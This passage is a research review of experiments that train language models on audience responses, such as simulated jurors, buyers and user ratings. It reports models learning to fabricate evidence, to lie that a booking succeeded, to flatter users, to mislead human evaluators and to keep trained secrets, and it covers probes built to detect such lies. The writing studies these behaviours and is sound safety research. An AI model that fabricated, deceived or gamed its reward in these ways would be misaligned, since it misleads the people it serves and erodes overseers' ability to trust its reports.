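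## Experiments that trained models on an audience's response

A few research groups have updated a model's weights based on an audience's response, rather than only selecting its most persuasive replies. These experiments give the most direct evidence of how rewarding attitude change affects a model. They mainly used small models and simulated audiences, so the strength of this evidence depends heavily on how closely those audiences resemble people.

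### The Old Bailey prosecutor

Wei and colleagues used 1,221 cases from trial records dated 1674 to 1913. Each case has a numbered list of evidence, such as what a constable found under a bed. The prosecutor model sees the whole list. The juror model sees a short description of the case and whatever the prosecutor chooses to present. Because the list is fixed, a checker can compare every claim in the prosecutor's speech with it. This kind of checking is much harder when a model argues about a topic such as immigration and can draw on anything it has read.

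The prosecutors were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, open models from the Chinese company Alibaba with about 4 and 8 billion weights. A larger Qwen model played the juror, and its weights stayed fixed. The juror replied to each of the prosecutor's three speeches and gave its probability of guilt. As a formula, the reward was

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1f,

where μ₀ and μ₃ are the juror's probabilities at the start and after the third speech, and f is the formatting score. The RL method compares several attempts at the same case and makes those that beat the group's average more likely. Wei and colleagues ran it for 100 steps on 1,121 of the cases and kept the other 100 for testing.

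The juror came in two versions. The neutral one started out 50% sure of guilt, while the stubborn one started at 10% and was instructed to discount vague or circumstantial points. Against the stubborn juror, training raised the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model, out of a possible 0.9. On average, the juror finished about 96% sure of guilt, across test cases that varied in strength.

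Fabrications rose over the same 100 steps from about one per game to more than six. Wei and colleagues counted them by using the juror's model in a separate role as a judge, with access to the evidence list. They instructed it to count only specific inventions, such as a named person, object, document or date that was not on the list, and to ignore exaggerations and bad inferences. In a trial over a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, the trained 4B model invented a handwritten note and a surveillance video from a public house, although the case came from the Old Bailey records, which end in 1913.

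The 4B model fabricated in 73% of games after training against the neutral juror and in nearly all of them after training against the stubborn one. Some arithmetic suggests why. The juror had instructions to update by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of guilt by the strength of the evidence. Suppose the honest evidence multiplies the odds by 9, and an invented witness multiplies them by a further 3:

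| Juror's starting probability | After the honest evidence | With the invented witness | Gain from inventing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 points |
| 10% | 50% | 75% | 25 points |

The same lie gains the prosecutor about four times as much with the stubborn juror because the honest case persuades that juror less, leaving more to gain by lying. The stubborn juror's instructions also asked for specific, well-supported proof, and a prosecutor who lacks such proof can invent it.

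Each juror was told in its prompt that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but that whatever it revealed was always true, so neither juror had much reason to doubt what it heard. The experiment therefore shows what training does when lies carry no risk of discovery, which is a worse incentive than most human persuaders face. The prosecutor was instructed to be honest, but the reward had more influence on its behavior.

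Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 14-billion-parameter model, but that is small by current standards. A frontier model might fabricate less at the start, which would slow the process, as in the toy calculation. It might also be better at inventing things a juror would believe.

### Which arguments earned the reward

Fabrication was one of 42 persuasion strategies that the judge looked for. Wei and colleagues class 31 of these as acceptable and 11 as misaligned. The misaligned ones either distort the facts or coerce the juror, for example by dictating what probability of guilt it should report. The average number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25%. Fabrications increased far more because each strategy counts only once per game in this average, however often the prosecutor uses it.

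To see which strategies worked, they had the two models argue under varied prompts, some of which allowed only one strategy, and got 8,800 usable games against the stubborn juror. Some cases are easier to win and some prompts produce better speeches, which would distort a raw correlation between a strategy's use and the juror's final belief. They therefore removed the average effect of each case and each set-up from both measures, then correlated what was left. If the juror usually ends at 60% in a given case and set-up but ends at 80% in one game, that game counts as 20 points above expectation.

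The strategies most strongly associated with a higher final belief included misrepresenting the evidence, coercing the juror's belief and giving false information, but also some acceptable ones, such as logical appeal. An honest prosecutor could therefore have earned a good reward. Wei and colleagues conclude that training could favour whichever high-reward habits were easiest to find. The limited supply of real evidence may also matter, because a prosecutor can always invent more witnesses. These findings are correlational, and speeches that contain fabrications may be persuasive for some other reason, such as being more detailed.

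The fabrication carried over to persuasion tasks that the models had never trained on. Wei and colleagues took two such tasks from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). In one, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house that has or lacks five features, such as a garage. In the other, a nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy. Models trained only as prosecutors fabricated substantially more in both tasks, and the 8B model's count more than doubled, so what they had learned was evidently not limited to courtroom fabrications. But both tasks also asked the model to persuade someone, so the result doesn't show whether it would fabricate when it hadn't been asked to persuade.

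The counts depend on a model judge. Doctoral students agreed with 95% of its verdicts on 30 games, but those games came from untrained models and models trained with a penalty for misaligned strategies, not from the models that fabricated most. The judge may also be too strict at times. Its instructions are not to count statements about what is absent from the record as fabrications, yet the paper's example of a fabricated claim is that no one reported seeing a phantom. Such errors could make the exact numbers wrong, but they are unlikely to explain a sixfold rise.

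### Smaller effects in sales, elections and social media

In other experiments the effect is weaker and less consistent. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real political candidates, or social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, each of whom read two competing messages and picked one. The reward was the audience's choice, which is closer to a sale than to a measured change of opinion.

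El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two messages about the same product, candidate or article, then learns to imitate the one that most of the audience preferred. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages. The idea is that the model can learn which part of a pitch worked from a remark such as "the battery life sold me", but not from a vote alone.

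After training, GPT-4o judged the messages that each model wrote about new items. The percentages of messages with each fault were:

| Fault | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented product | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Campaign disinformation | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
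| Populist rhetoric | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in posts | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% increase in Qwen's disinformation on social media, from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. If the model wrote one post for each of the 1,024 test articles, the number of posts containing disinformation rose from about 17 to about 49. The 57% increase in misrepresented products is a rise from about 9 pitches to about 15, which could easily be chance. Qwen also made no real gain in sales, since its pitches after training won only 50.08% of contests against the untrained model's.

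El and Zou's summary also pairs results from different runs. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure from Llama with text feedback. The rejection fine-tuning run, which had the larger sales gain, increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

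Disinformation in Llama's social media posts instead fell with both methods, by more than a quarter with text feedback, even though the trained models won more contests than the original. Training on an audience's choices can evidently make a model more accurate, at least when it starts out making many errors. Still, nine of the ten combinations of model and fault got worse, and that consistency is better evidence of a general tendency than most of the individual increases are.

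Weak training probably explains much of the difference from the Old Bailey results. El and Zou trained their models for one pass on winning messages, each chosen from a pair. If a share p of messages contains a falsehood, the chance that a pair includes at least one such message is 1 − (1 − p)², or slightly under 2p when p is small. Even if the audience always preferred the false message, the share of winning messages with a falsehood would only about double.

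Qwen's disinformation nearly tripled under text feedback, so selecting false posts can't be the whole explanation. Another possible explanation is that the audience likes specific details, and a model that learns to supply more of them will get more of them wrong. In one of El and Zou's examples, the untrained model described a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, without giving any figures. After rejection fine-tuning, the model gave the article's correct toll of at least 78 dead and 180 injured. After text feedback, it wrote that 80 had died. Hackenburg and colleagues' models likewise made more false claims when they made more claims overall.

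A human check matched the judge's verdicts on 88 of 100 messages. Four of the 12 disagreements were about what counts as encouraging unsafe behaviour, and two were about each of the other four faults. El and Zou also repeated the training with an audience described by age, education and income instead of biographies, and most of the faults increased again. All the models had instructions to stay truthful.

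### Training against dishonesty

Persuasion training can make a model more likely to fabricate. To counter this, Wei and colleagues first told the prosecutor which of the 42 strategies were forbidden. Before any RL, this reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6% for the 4B model and 14% for the 8B model.

Training the prosecutor to imitate games in which the judge had found no misaligned strategy worked better. The 614 games were written either by the model itself or by GPT-5.4-mini. Together with the guidance, this training reduced misaligned strategies by 16% to 45%. RL on belief shift then quickly brought them back, although models that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini still used them somewhat less than the others. In some games, the model correctly listed the forbidden strategies in its written reasoning but still used them in its speech.

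Changing the reward had a more lasting effect. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 for each misaligned strategy that the judge found in a game. After 200 steps, models with this penalty and the written guidance used 57% (4B) and 55% (8B) fewer misaligned strategies than before training. Starting from GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations increased the reductions to 72% and 61%. These runs also serve as a control for the main experiment. They used RL with the same trials and juror, but misconduct fell, so the rise in the main experiment came from what the reward favoured, not from RL itself.

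Prosecutors trained to be honest still became more persuasive, but they improved less than those trained without a penalty. The shift in the juror's belief grew by 27% and 26% with the penalty, and by 31% and 49% with both the penalty and the demonstrations, compared with 76% and 132% with no penalty and the plain prompt. Wei and colleagues judge the best of the penalised models to be about as good as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 at persuading by clean methods.

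The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion, perhaps partly because the judge records only whether each strategy appeared in a game, not how often. A prosecutor loses 0.3 whether it invents one witness or six. Penalizing each false claim would fix this, provided the judge could count them reliably. The same judge imposed the penalty and measured the improvement, so the models may have learned partly to avoid the behavior it detects. The students' check counts against this, since two of the four models they sampled had trained with the penalty.

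An extra training task taught the models to spot fabrications almost perfectly, but they went on using about as many misaligned strategies as before.

Abdulhai and colleagues put the listener's accuracy into the reward. Their measure, belief misalignment, compares what the listener believes before and after the conversation with the truth:

(distance from the truth at the end − distance at the start) ÷ number of messages from the speaker.

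Suppose a house has no garage, but a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that it has one. If three messages from the seller raise that estimate to 95%, the buyer has moved 0.45 further from the truth, for a score of 0.15 per message. If the seller instead admits that there is no garage, and the estimate falls to 5% over three messages, the score is −0.15. The score also rises when a seller misleads without saying anything false, for instance by praising the driveway until the buyer assumes there is a garage. It doesn't depend on what the speaker believes, so a high score can reflect an honest mistake as well as deception. Across 60 dialogues, it correlated at 0.79 with people's ratings of how deceptive the speaker was, more strongly than the four other measures that Abdulhai and colleagues tried.

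They then trained Llama-3.1-8B as the house seller, rewarding it for keeping misalignment low. Misalignment, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.11 after the most effective training, compared with 0.49 for Meta's own instruction-trained version of the model, a 77.6% reduction. Asking for honesty in the prompt was much less reliable. A larger Llama model's misalignment score was 0.75 with instructions to be truthful and 0.67 without them.

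Abdulhai and colleagues say that this did not significantly reduce the seller's success, but the average success score fell from 0.53 to 0.40. Results varied so much between conversations that the size of the drop is unclear. Supervised fine-tuning on filtered dialogues looks like a better tradeoff, since it cut misalignment to 0.25 while success stayed at 0.52. The clean demonstrations in the Old Bailey experiment also worked at first, but those models, unlike the one fine-tuned on filtered dialogues, were then trained on a reward for persuasion.

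One of the runs rewarded only the seller's success, which should have been the closest to a reward for persuasion. Misalignment was 0.44, about the same as for the original model. But the training didn't make the seller more successful, so this result isn't evidence that rewarding success is harmless.

Both methods depend on someone knowing the facts. This is easy with an evidence list or a house with five features, but not with a political argument or a sales call about next year's prices.

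### When the reward is approval

Companies already collect data on whether users liked an answer, which is a different kind of audience response. Rewarding approval doesn't give the model a fixed side to argue for. It tends to move the model towards the user's opinion, while rewarding attitude change makes the model try to move the user towards its own side. The two can overlap, because one way to get approval is to change what a person wants or believes.

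An earlier paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), reported both effects. Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. On political questions, the model learned to agree with even the most extreme views. In another task, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. The simulation assumed that those who went ahead would enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Although the ratings did not explicitly reward persuasion, the model learned to persuade users by leaving out the risks, and many more went ahead.

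In a third task, the model tried to book a ticket, and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. As in the Old Bailey case, the listener supplying the reward had no way to check the claim.

Williams and colleagues also found that a model can restrict such behaviour to the people it works on. They described some users of a therapy chatbot as gullible or dependent, and only these users rewarded it for encouraging their worst impulses. Even when they were just 2% of all users, the model learned to treat them harmfully and everyone else properly. If it couldn't have told them apart, encouraging everybody would have lost it the approval of the other 98%. A persuader trained on a mixed audience might likewise tell the truth to sceptics and invent evidence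 for the credulous. The average number of fabrications would then greatly understate the harm.

Their attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Letting another model veto harmful conversations worked better, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about the booking and started talking users out of their trips, which was a less obvious problem. Public tests for flattery and toxic language often detected no change in the harmful models.

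Something similar happened in a product that hundreds of millions of people used. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It started withdrawing the update four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. In a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its user forum, the company attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

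The warning signs were weak because the audience was pleased. The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. Faults in a persuasion reward could go unnoticed in the same way, since people who have just been persuaded usually think the argument was sound.

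This case matters because the ratings came from real people and the model was large. It is weaker evidence about cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and published no comparison between versions with and without the new reward. The fault was also agreeableness, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that GPT-4o began inventing facts to persuade people of a position.

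### Whether simulated audiences respond as people do

Apart from GPT-4o, the models in these experiments learned what persuades other models. If simulated listeners respond differently from people, the training may produce dishonesty that a human audience wouldn't reward, or fail to produce dishonesty that it would.

The most direct comparison of models with people found only weak agreement about which replies were persuasive. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and mark the replies that changed it. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's view and the other hadn't. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, played the original poster and decided whether each reply had changed their view. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.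 On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the best model scored 0.178.

Both people and models found longer replies and replies with links more convincing, but replies that brought in new material worked better on people and worse on models. A confident tone helped persuade people but made no clear difference to models. Purely emotional appeals succeeded with 42% of people and 24% of models, though there were only about 60 such replies. Models gave more weight than people did to personal expertise and cited authorities. A persuader trained on a simulated audience could therefore learn to invent credentials more often than a human audience would reward.

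A simulated audience can still be useful despite low agreement on individual replies. Whether an argument changes someone's mind depends on who they are, and the models had only what the posters had written. A human stranger might not have guessed much better. For training, the simulated audience may only need to predict which arguments work on average. The differences between what persuaded people and what persuaded the models suggest that its predictions are only partly right.

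The wording of the instructions also mattered. All eight models became harder to persuade when they were told to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer instead of playing the poster. Chen and colleagues think a model playing the poster tends to give in to whoever is addressing it, much as chatbots give in to their users. The Old Bailey juror also heard the prosecutor's case in the first person.

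The choice of listener model can matter even more. Cheng and You had DeepSeek-R1 argue for various claims to three small models. After a single message, Llama-3.1-8B had moved by an average of 0.23 on a seven-point scale and Mistral-7B by 1.48, more than six times as far. They trained their own small persuader against Llama alone, and it also became more persuasive to the other two, which they take as a sign that it hadn't simply learned to exploit Llama. Wei and colleagues got comparable results for their remedies with a DeepSeek model as the juror. But Chen and colleagues found that models agree with one another considerably more than with people, so a trick that works on several models may still fail on a human.

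In Cheng and You's study, 45 people read transcripts and assessed the simulated listener's decisions after each round. Their assessments test whether the listener's changes of opinion looked plausible, but not whether the readers would have changed their own opinions, or by as much.

A more systematic approach is to specify how the listener should reason. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, created the Old Bailey game that Wei and colleagues later used. They found that large models come fairly close to Bayes' rule by default, while people often depart from it. One standard formula for such departures, known as Grether's model, is

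odds of guilt after the evidence = (strength of the evidence)^β × (odds before)^α.

Setting both α and β to 1 gives Bayes' rule. Someone with a β below 1 reacts too weakly to evidence, and someone with an α below 1 gives too little weight to their prior beliefs.

These numbers affect how much a prosecutor gains by lying. In the earlier example, an invented witness raised the stubborn juror from 50% to 75%. With β at 0.5, honest evidence takes the same juror to 25%, and the invented witness raises that to about 37%, a gain of 12 points instead of 25. A human jury that reacts this weakly to evidence would give a prosecutor model less reason to fabricate evidence than Wei and colleagues' juror did, while a jury that overreacts could give it more.

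Cheng and colleagues also trained small models against a range of such jurors. These models changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models trained only against Bayesian jurors, even when the listener was GPT-5-mini. Training against a varied audience may therefore make a model more persuasive, but it won't make the model more honest if every juror accepts whatever it is told.

El and Zou hope that real people would punish fabrication because they can draw on what they already know. Experiments with human listeners only partly support this. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers grew warier, but in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Replacing the simulated juror with a human audience might remove the extra reward for fabrication without adding much of a penalty.

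Testing this properly would mean training a model on real people's reactions and counting its fabrications as it learned. That would be expensive and would involve misleading the participants. A cheaper step is to improve the simulated audience first. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) tracked people's beliefs turn by turn as they talked with persuasive models. Such records could show whether a simulated juror's beliefs shift at the same points in a conversation as a person's, and whether an invented witness persuades both.

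## Tests of whether trained persuaders recognise their own falsehoods

Counting a model's fabrications measures how often it departs from the evidence, but not whether it recognises that it has done so. A model that had persuaded itself, as human persuaders can, would no longer recognise its invented claims as invented. Experimenters learned what human debaters believed by asking them in private and paying them for accurate answers. Money gives a model no incentive to answer accurately, so researchers need other evidence of what it believes.

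### What can count as a model's belief

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes a claim: the prompt contains clear evidence for it, the model states it consistently once researchers remove any pressure to say otherwise, or the model did well in training that required learning it. Researchers also look for beliefs in a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, but all four kinds of evidence can mislead.

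The Old Bailey prosecutor had the full list of evidence in its prompt, but that doesn't show it recognised that its handwritten note was invented. A model may not use every fact in its prompt, and a small model can fail to keep track of a long list.

Answers to neutral questions are noisy. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), a study of the probabilities that models state, repeated answers to the same prompt had a standard deviation of about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling the models that they would be scored by mean squared error shifted the answers by about 0.12 on average, and by 0.22 for a Llama model. If those comparisons used single answers, noise alone would produce differences of about 0.14, so only the Llama model clearly responded to the wording. The two sides' factual beliefs in the debate study differed by about 7 points out of 100. With this much noise,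 researchers could detect a gap that small between two models only by averaging over many questions.

It isn't obvious that the concept of belief applies to language models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred a single hidden quantity from a model's answers, interpreted it as the model's degree of belief, and tested whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. It did for highly capable models, and the predictions were generally better for more capable models. The concept may therefore fit least well for the small models that researchers have trained to persuade.

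Training a model to assert something does not settle whether the model believes it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green. The model might be lying, it might have come to believe the claim, or it might have learned to say it as a reflex, with no sense that it is false.

Activations also depend on the conversation, though they seem to offer a way to test a model without relying on what it says. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), researchers replayed pre-written conversations to a model, including one in which the assistant talks about chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The internal signal that separates factual from non-factual answers stayed roughly the same for general questions but reversed for questions about the subject of the conversation.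 The model's beliefs about chakras may have changed, or it may have been tracking what was true in the story. Arguing for the claims can't have caused the reversal, because the model hadn't written the lines itself.

### Prosecutors judging their own inventions

Wei and colleagues tested whether their prosecutors could recognise invented evidence. For each of the two model sizes, they collected 100 fabricated claims from each of three versions (before RL, after 50 steps and after 100 steps). Every version then judged all three sets, and the researchers recorded how often it accepted an invented claim as a true fact about the case.

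They asked in two ways. For the direct question, they gave the case background and the list of evidence but left out the trial. For the in-role question, they replayed the trial until just before the fabrication, then had the judge interrupt and require the prosecutor to answer truthfully for the record.

Later versions accepted more of the same invented claims than earlier versions did. All versions made more errors in role than when asked directly. But the claims invented later in training were easier to spot, perhaps because a surveillance video in an Old Bailey trial is a more obvious invention than a slightly wrong detail. These results pull in different directions, as some invented error rates show:

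| Version judging the claims | Claims invented before RL | Claims invented after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 10% |
| After 100 steps | 45% | 20% |

The trained version is worse at judging both sets, but it misses a smaller share of its own fabrications (20%) than the untrained version misses of its own (30%). If fabrications rise from one per game to six, which is roughly what happened, the number the model would recognise if asked rises from 0.7 to 4.8 per game, and the number it would miss rises from 0.3 to 1.2. Persuasion training could therefore increase both lies and honest errors. Wei and colleagues conclude that the fabrications come from both.

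A model that recognises a claim as false when asked may not have recognised it while writing. The in-role question comes closest to testing that moment, but its answers are harder to interpret. Wei and colleagues attribute the extra errors to the pressure of the role, but the replayed trial also makes the prompt longer, which could distract a small model. A model that stays in character might also vouch for its case even when the judge demands the truth.

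### Lost skill or a changed mind

All the claims in the recognition test were fabricated, so a model that had only become more willing to answer "true" would seem to have lost the ability to recognise falsehoods. Suppose a model accepts 30% of fabricated claims and 90% of genuine ones before training, and 45% and 95% afterwards. By the standard measure in signal detection theory, which separates the ability to discriminate from the tendency to say yes, the model tells them apart almost as well as before. It would be unsurprising if rewarding a model for presenting fabricated claims as fact made it more willing to answer "true".

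Even if the ability declined, the model may have lost a skill rather than shifted towards the prosecution. The debating experiment could detect self-persuasion because it compared people on opposite sides, but Wei and colleagues trained only prosecutors. Training a second copy of the model for the defence, then asking both copies about invented claims, some favouring the prosecution and some the defence, would separate the two explanations. If the copies have persuaded themselves, each should become more accepting of claims that favour its own side. If both get worse at judging all the claims, they have lost a skill.

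Lost skill currently looks like the better explanation. To answer the direct question, the model has to compare a sentence with a list, and the reward for persuasion did nothing to maintain that ability. The trained versions also missed more of the claims that earlier versions had written, so they weren't simply standing by their own words. Their errors don't look much like the debaters' either. Debaters shifted by a few points on facts they were unsure about, such as the result of a survey, whereas a prosecutor model that accepts an invented document despite having the evidence list is making a much cruder mistake.

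Wei and colleagues also tried to repair the skill by having the prosecutors label statements as true or false during persuasion training, using the in-role question. The statements included 481 examples of each of four kinds: fabrications, genuine items of evidence, genuine items with one detail changed, and reworded genuine items. Without the last two kinds, the models could have judged by length, since the fabrications averaged under 10 words and the genuine items about 33. The researchers set the strength of the extra task so that its effect on the weights was a quarter as strong as that of the persuasion reward.

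The models became almost perfect at spotting fabrications, but the number of misaligned strategies per game hardly changed. Penalising misaligned strategies sharply reduced misconduct but didn't significantly improve recognition. If the prosecutors had misbehaved because they sincerely mistook their inventions for evidence, learning to spot fabrications should have reduced their misconduct. These results are the strongest evidence in the experiment against a human-like process in which persuaders assert falsehoods confidently because they have come to believe them.

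The measure counts each strategy once per game, so it would miss a fall from six fabrications to three in a game. The models may also have learned to judge statements shown to them without learning to check their own sentences as they write.

Some of the reasoning the models wrote before their speeches suggests that they made no such check. In one case, a horse-dealer named Samuel Harvey was accused of assaulting an attorney on 3 November 1849. The 4B model, whose prompt listed forbidden strategies, wrote that it would make no false claims or misrepresentations. In the same passage, it planned to present a letter from the attorney's secretary, but there was no such letter in the evidence. Its speech dated the letter 1 November, "just one week before the assault", although the dates are two days apart.

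Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that the model may not recognise that it is fabricating. But the model's reasoning started from what the juror still needed, which was something more decisive than circumstantial evidence, and then described a document that would provide it. In a forgery case where the juror was already 92% sure, the model likewise reasoned that a handwriting expert, a bank record and perhaps a tape recording of a confession would remove the remaining doubt. Its speech then presented all three as numbered items of evidence. As far as written reasoning can be trusted, this looks more like indifference to truth than like lying or misremembering.

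### Claims that stop following beliefs

Liang and colleagues' index measures that indifference. They call it the Bullshit Index, after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. The correlation r between beliefs and claims, which gives the index as 1 − |r|, can be written as

r = (b₁ − b₀) ÷ σ × √(q(1 − q)).

Here b₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it asserts, b₀ is its average belief in those it denies, σ is the standard deviation of all its beliefs, and q is the share of statements it asserts.

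Suppose a shopping assistant's beliefs in four statements about a product are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, so σ is 0.316. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, b₁ is 0.8, b₀ is 0.2 and q is 0.5, which gives r = 0.95 and an index of 0.05. If training leads it to assert the third statement too, b₁ falls to 0.633, b₀ falls to 0.1 and q rises to 0.75. Then r is 0.73 and the index is 0.27, although the assistant's beliefs haven't changed.

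In Liang and colleagues' experiment, a customer wanted a particular feature, and the assistant could see whether the cheapest product had it. RLHF rewarded the assistant for satisfying the customer immediately. The percentages of replies claiming that the product had the feature were:

| What the assistant could see | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after | Llama-2-7B before | Llama-2-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
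| The product has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 |
| No information | 20.9 | 84.5 | 22.3 | 79.1 |
| The product lacks it | 11.8 | 67.9 | 18.8 | 70.9 |

The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF (confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355), which Liang and colleagues put down to lost commitment, not confusion.

The change is large, but "indifference" may overstate it. Llama-3-8B still made the claim 30 points more often when it was true than when it was false. In the four-statement example, the assistant's index rose by 0.22 only because it lowered its threshold for asserting something from above 0.3 to above 0.1. A seller who does that still consults the same beliefs but applies a different decision rule to them, as Pinker's argument about thermometers and sweaters would predict.

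The index can also be high for a reason unrelated to training. Liang and colleagues report values of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, but they used only scenarios in which the product or service had a known flaw. If a model's beliefs hardly vary across such scenarios, there is little for its claims to correlate with. (The correlations printed beside these values, −0.48 and −0.13, would give 0.52 and 0.87 under the formula, so one set of numbers must be wrong.)

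A model can also mislead people while believing everything it says. Liang and colleagues estimated how much different kinds of misleading language reduced the value users got from their choices. After RLHF, the loss associated with true but misleading statements grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while the loss from unsupported claims stayed between 0.5 and 0.6. An assistant that praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its risks has told no falsehoods, so it would pass any test of whether it recognises its own.

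### Convincing people of wrong answers

An earlier experiment seemed to show models learning to deceive the people who evaluate them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. People had three minutes to check an answer or ten to check a program. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work after RLHF, but the work was barely more correct. With a reward model built for the story task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points. The story model had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence.

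Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. This type of probe had detected flawed code almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it. It did no better than chance on the models trained with RLHF.

ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* casts doubt on what these models could have known. It reports that the training code cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it could reward only an argument that sounded right. In reruns of the original set-up, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. When the critics restored the full stories and switched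 to a newer model, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%.

The rerun covered only one of the three set-ups and used no human evaluators, so the original result may partly hold. But the story model had no way to work out the right answer, so it can't have been hiding it. It guessed and then defended the guess, which is closer to indifference to the truth than to lying. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short. A probe for deliberate deception can't detect any in a model that can't tell its answer is wrong, which may be one reason the probe failed.

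### Probes for knowing falsehoods

A proper test of a probe requires models that can be shown to believe the opposite of what they say. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to have a secret and deny it. One version held that the user was a woman, used this when relevant, and denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers checked that the belief was more than a memorised response by setting tasks that drew on it indirectly, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form shows the speaker's gender. The versions based on the newer model used the trained gender in 78% of such tasks.

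The detectors that worked on ordinary lies mostly failed on the trained secrets. Cooney and colleagues scored them by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. The two probes and a third method, based on the model's answers to unrelated questions, scored 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt had told the model to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained secrets. A judge model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the secrets, partly because Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the secret.

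Any test of whether a trained persuader recognises its own falsehoods would be circular. To prove that a model is lying, researchers must first show what it believes, which is itself a form of lie detection.

Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results a few months later, with larger probes and about 153,000 training transcripts. Nearly all the falsehoods in those transcripts were easy to label because they contradicted a well-known fact or something earlier in the conversation. But the probes also detected falsehoods that no one could identify from the transcript alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested them on eight models with trained secrets, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. On five of the eight, the probes ranked a random lie above a random honest denial 90% to 99.7% of the time.

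The probes did as well on a case closer to persuasion. Models developed in China sometimes repeat the government's position on sensitive subjects and sometimes answer truthfully. Except on the smallest model, the probes separated the false answers from the truthful ones with a score of at least 98%. So at least some falsehoods instilled by training remain distinguishable inside the model.

A much simpler method did about as well as the probes on the trained secrets. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no", which are informative even when the model denies lying. Its median score was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for their most flexible probe.

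The probes scored only 63% on a model trained to underperform in mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model didn't believe it had this goal when they asked, and the score rose to 93% once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. They may be right, but any low score could mean either that the probe failed or that the model lacked the belief. Telling these apart requires independent evidence, which they sought with a separate tool for reading activations.

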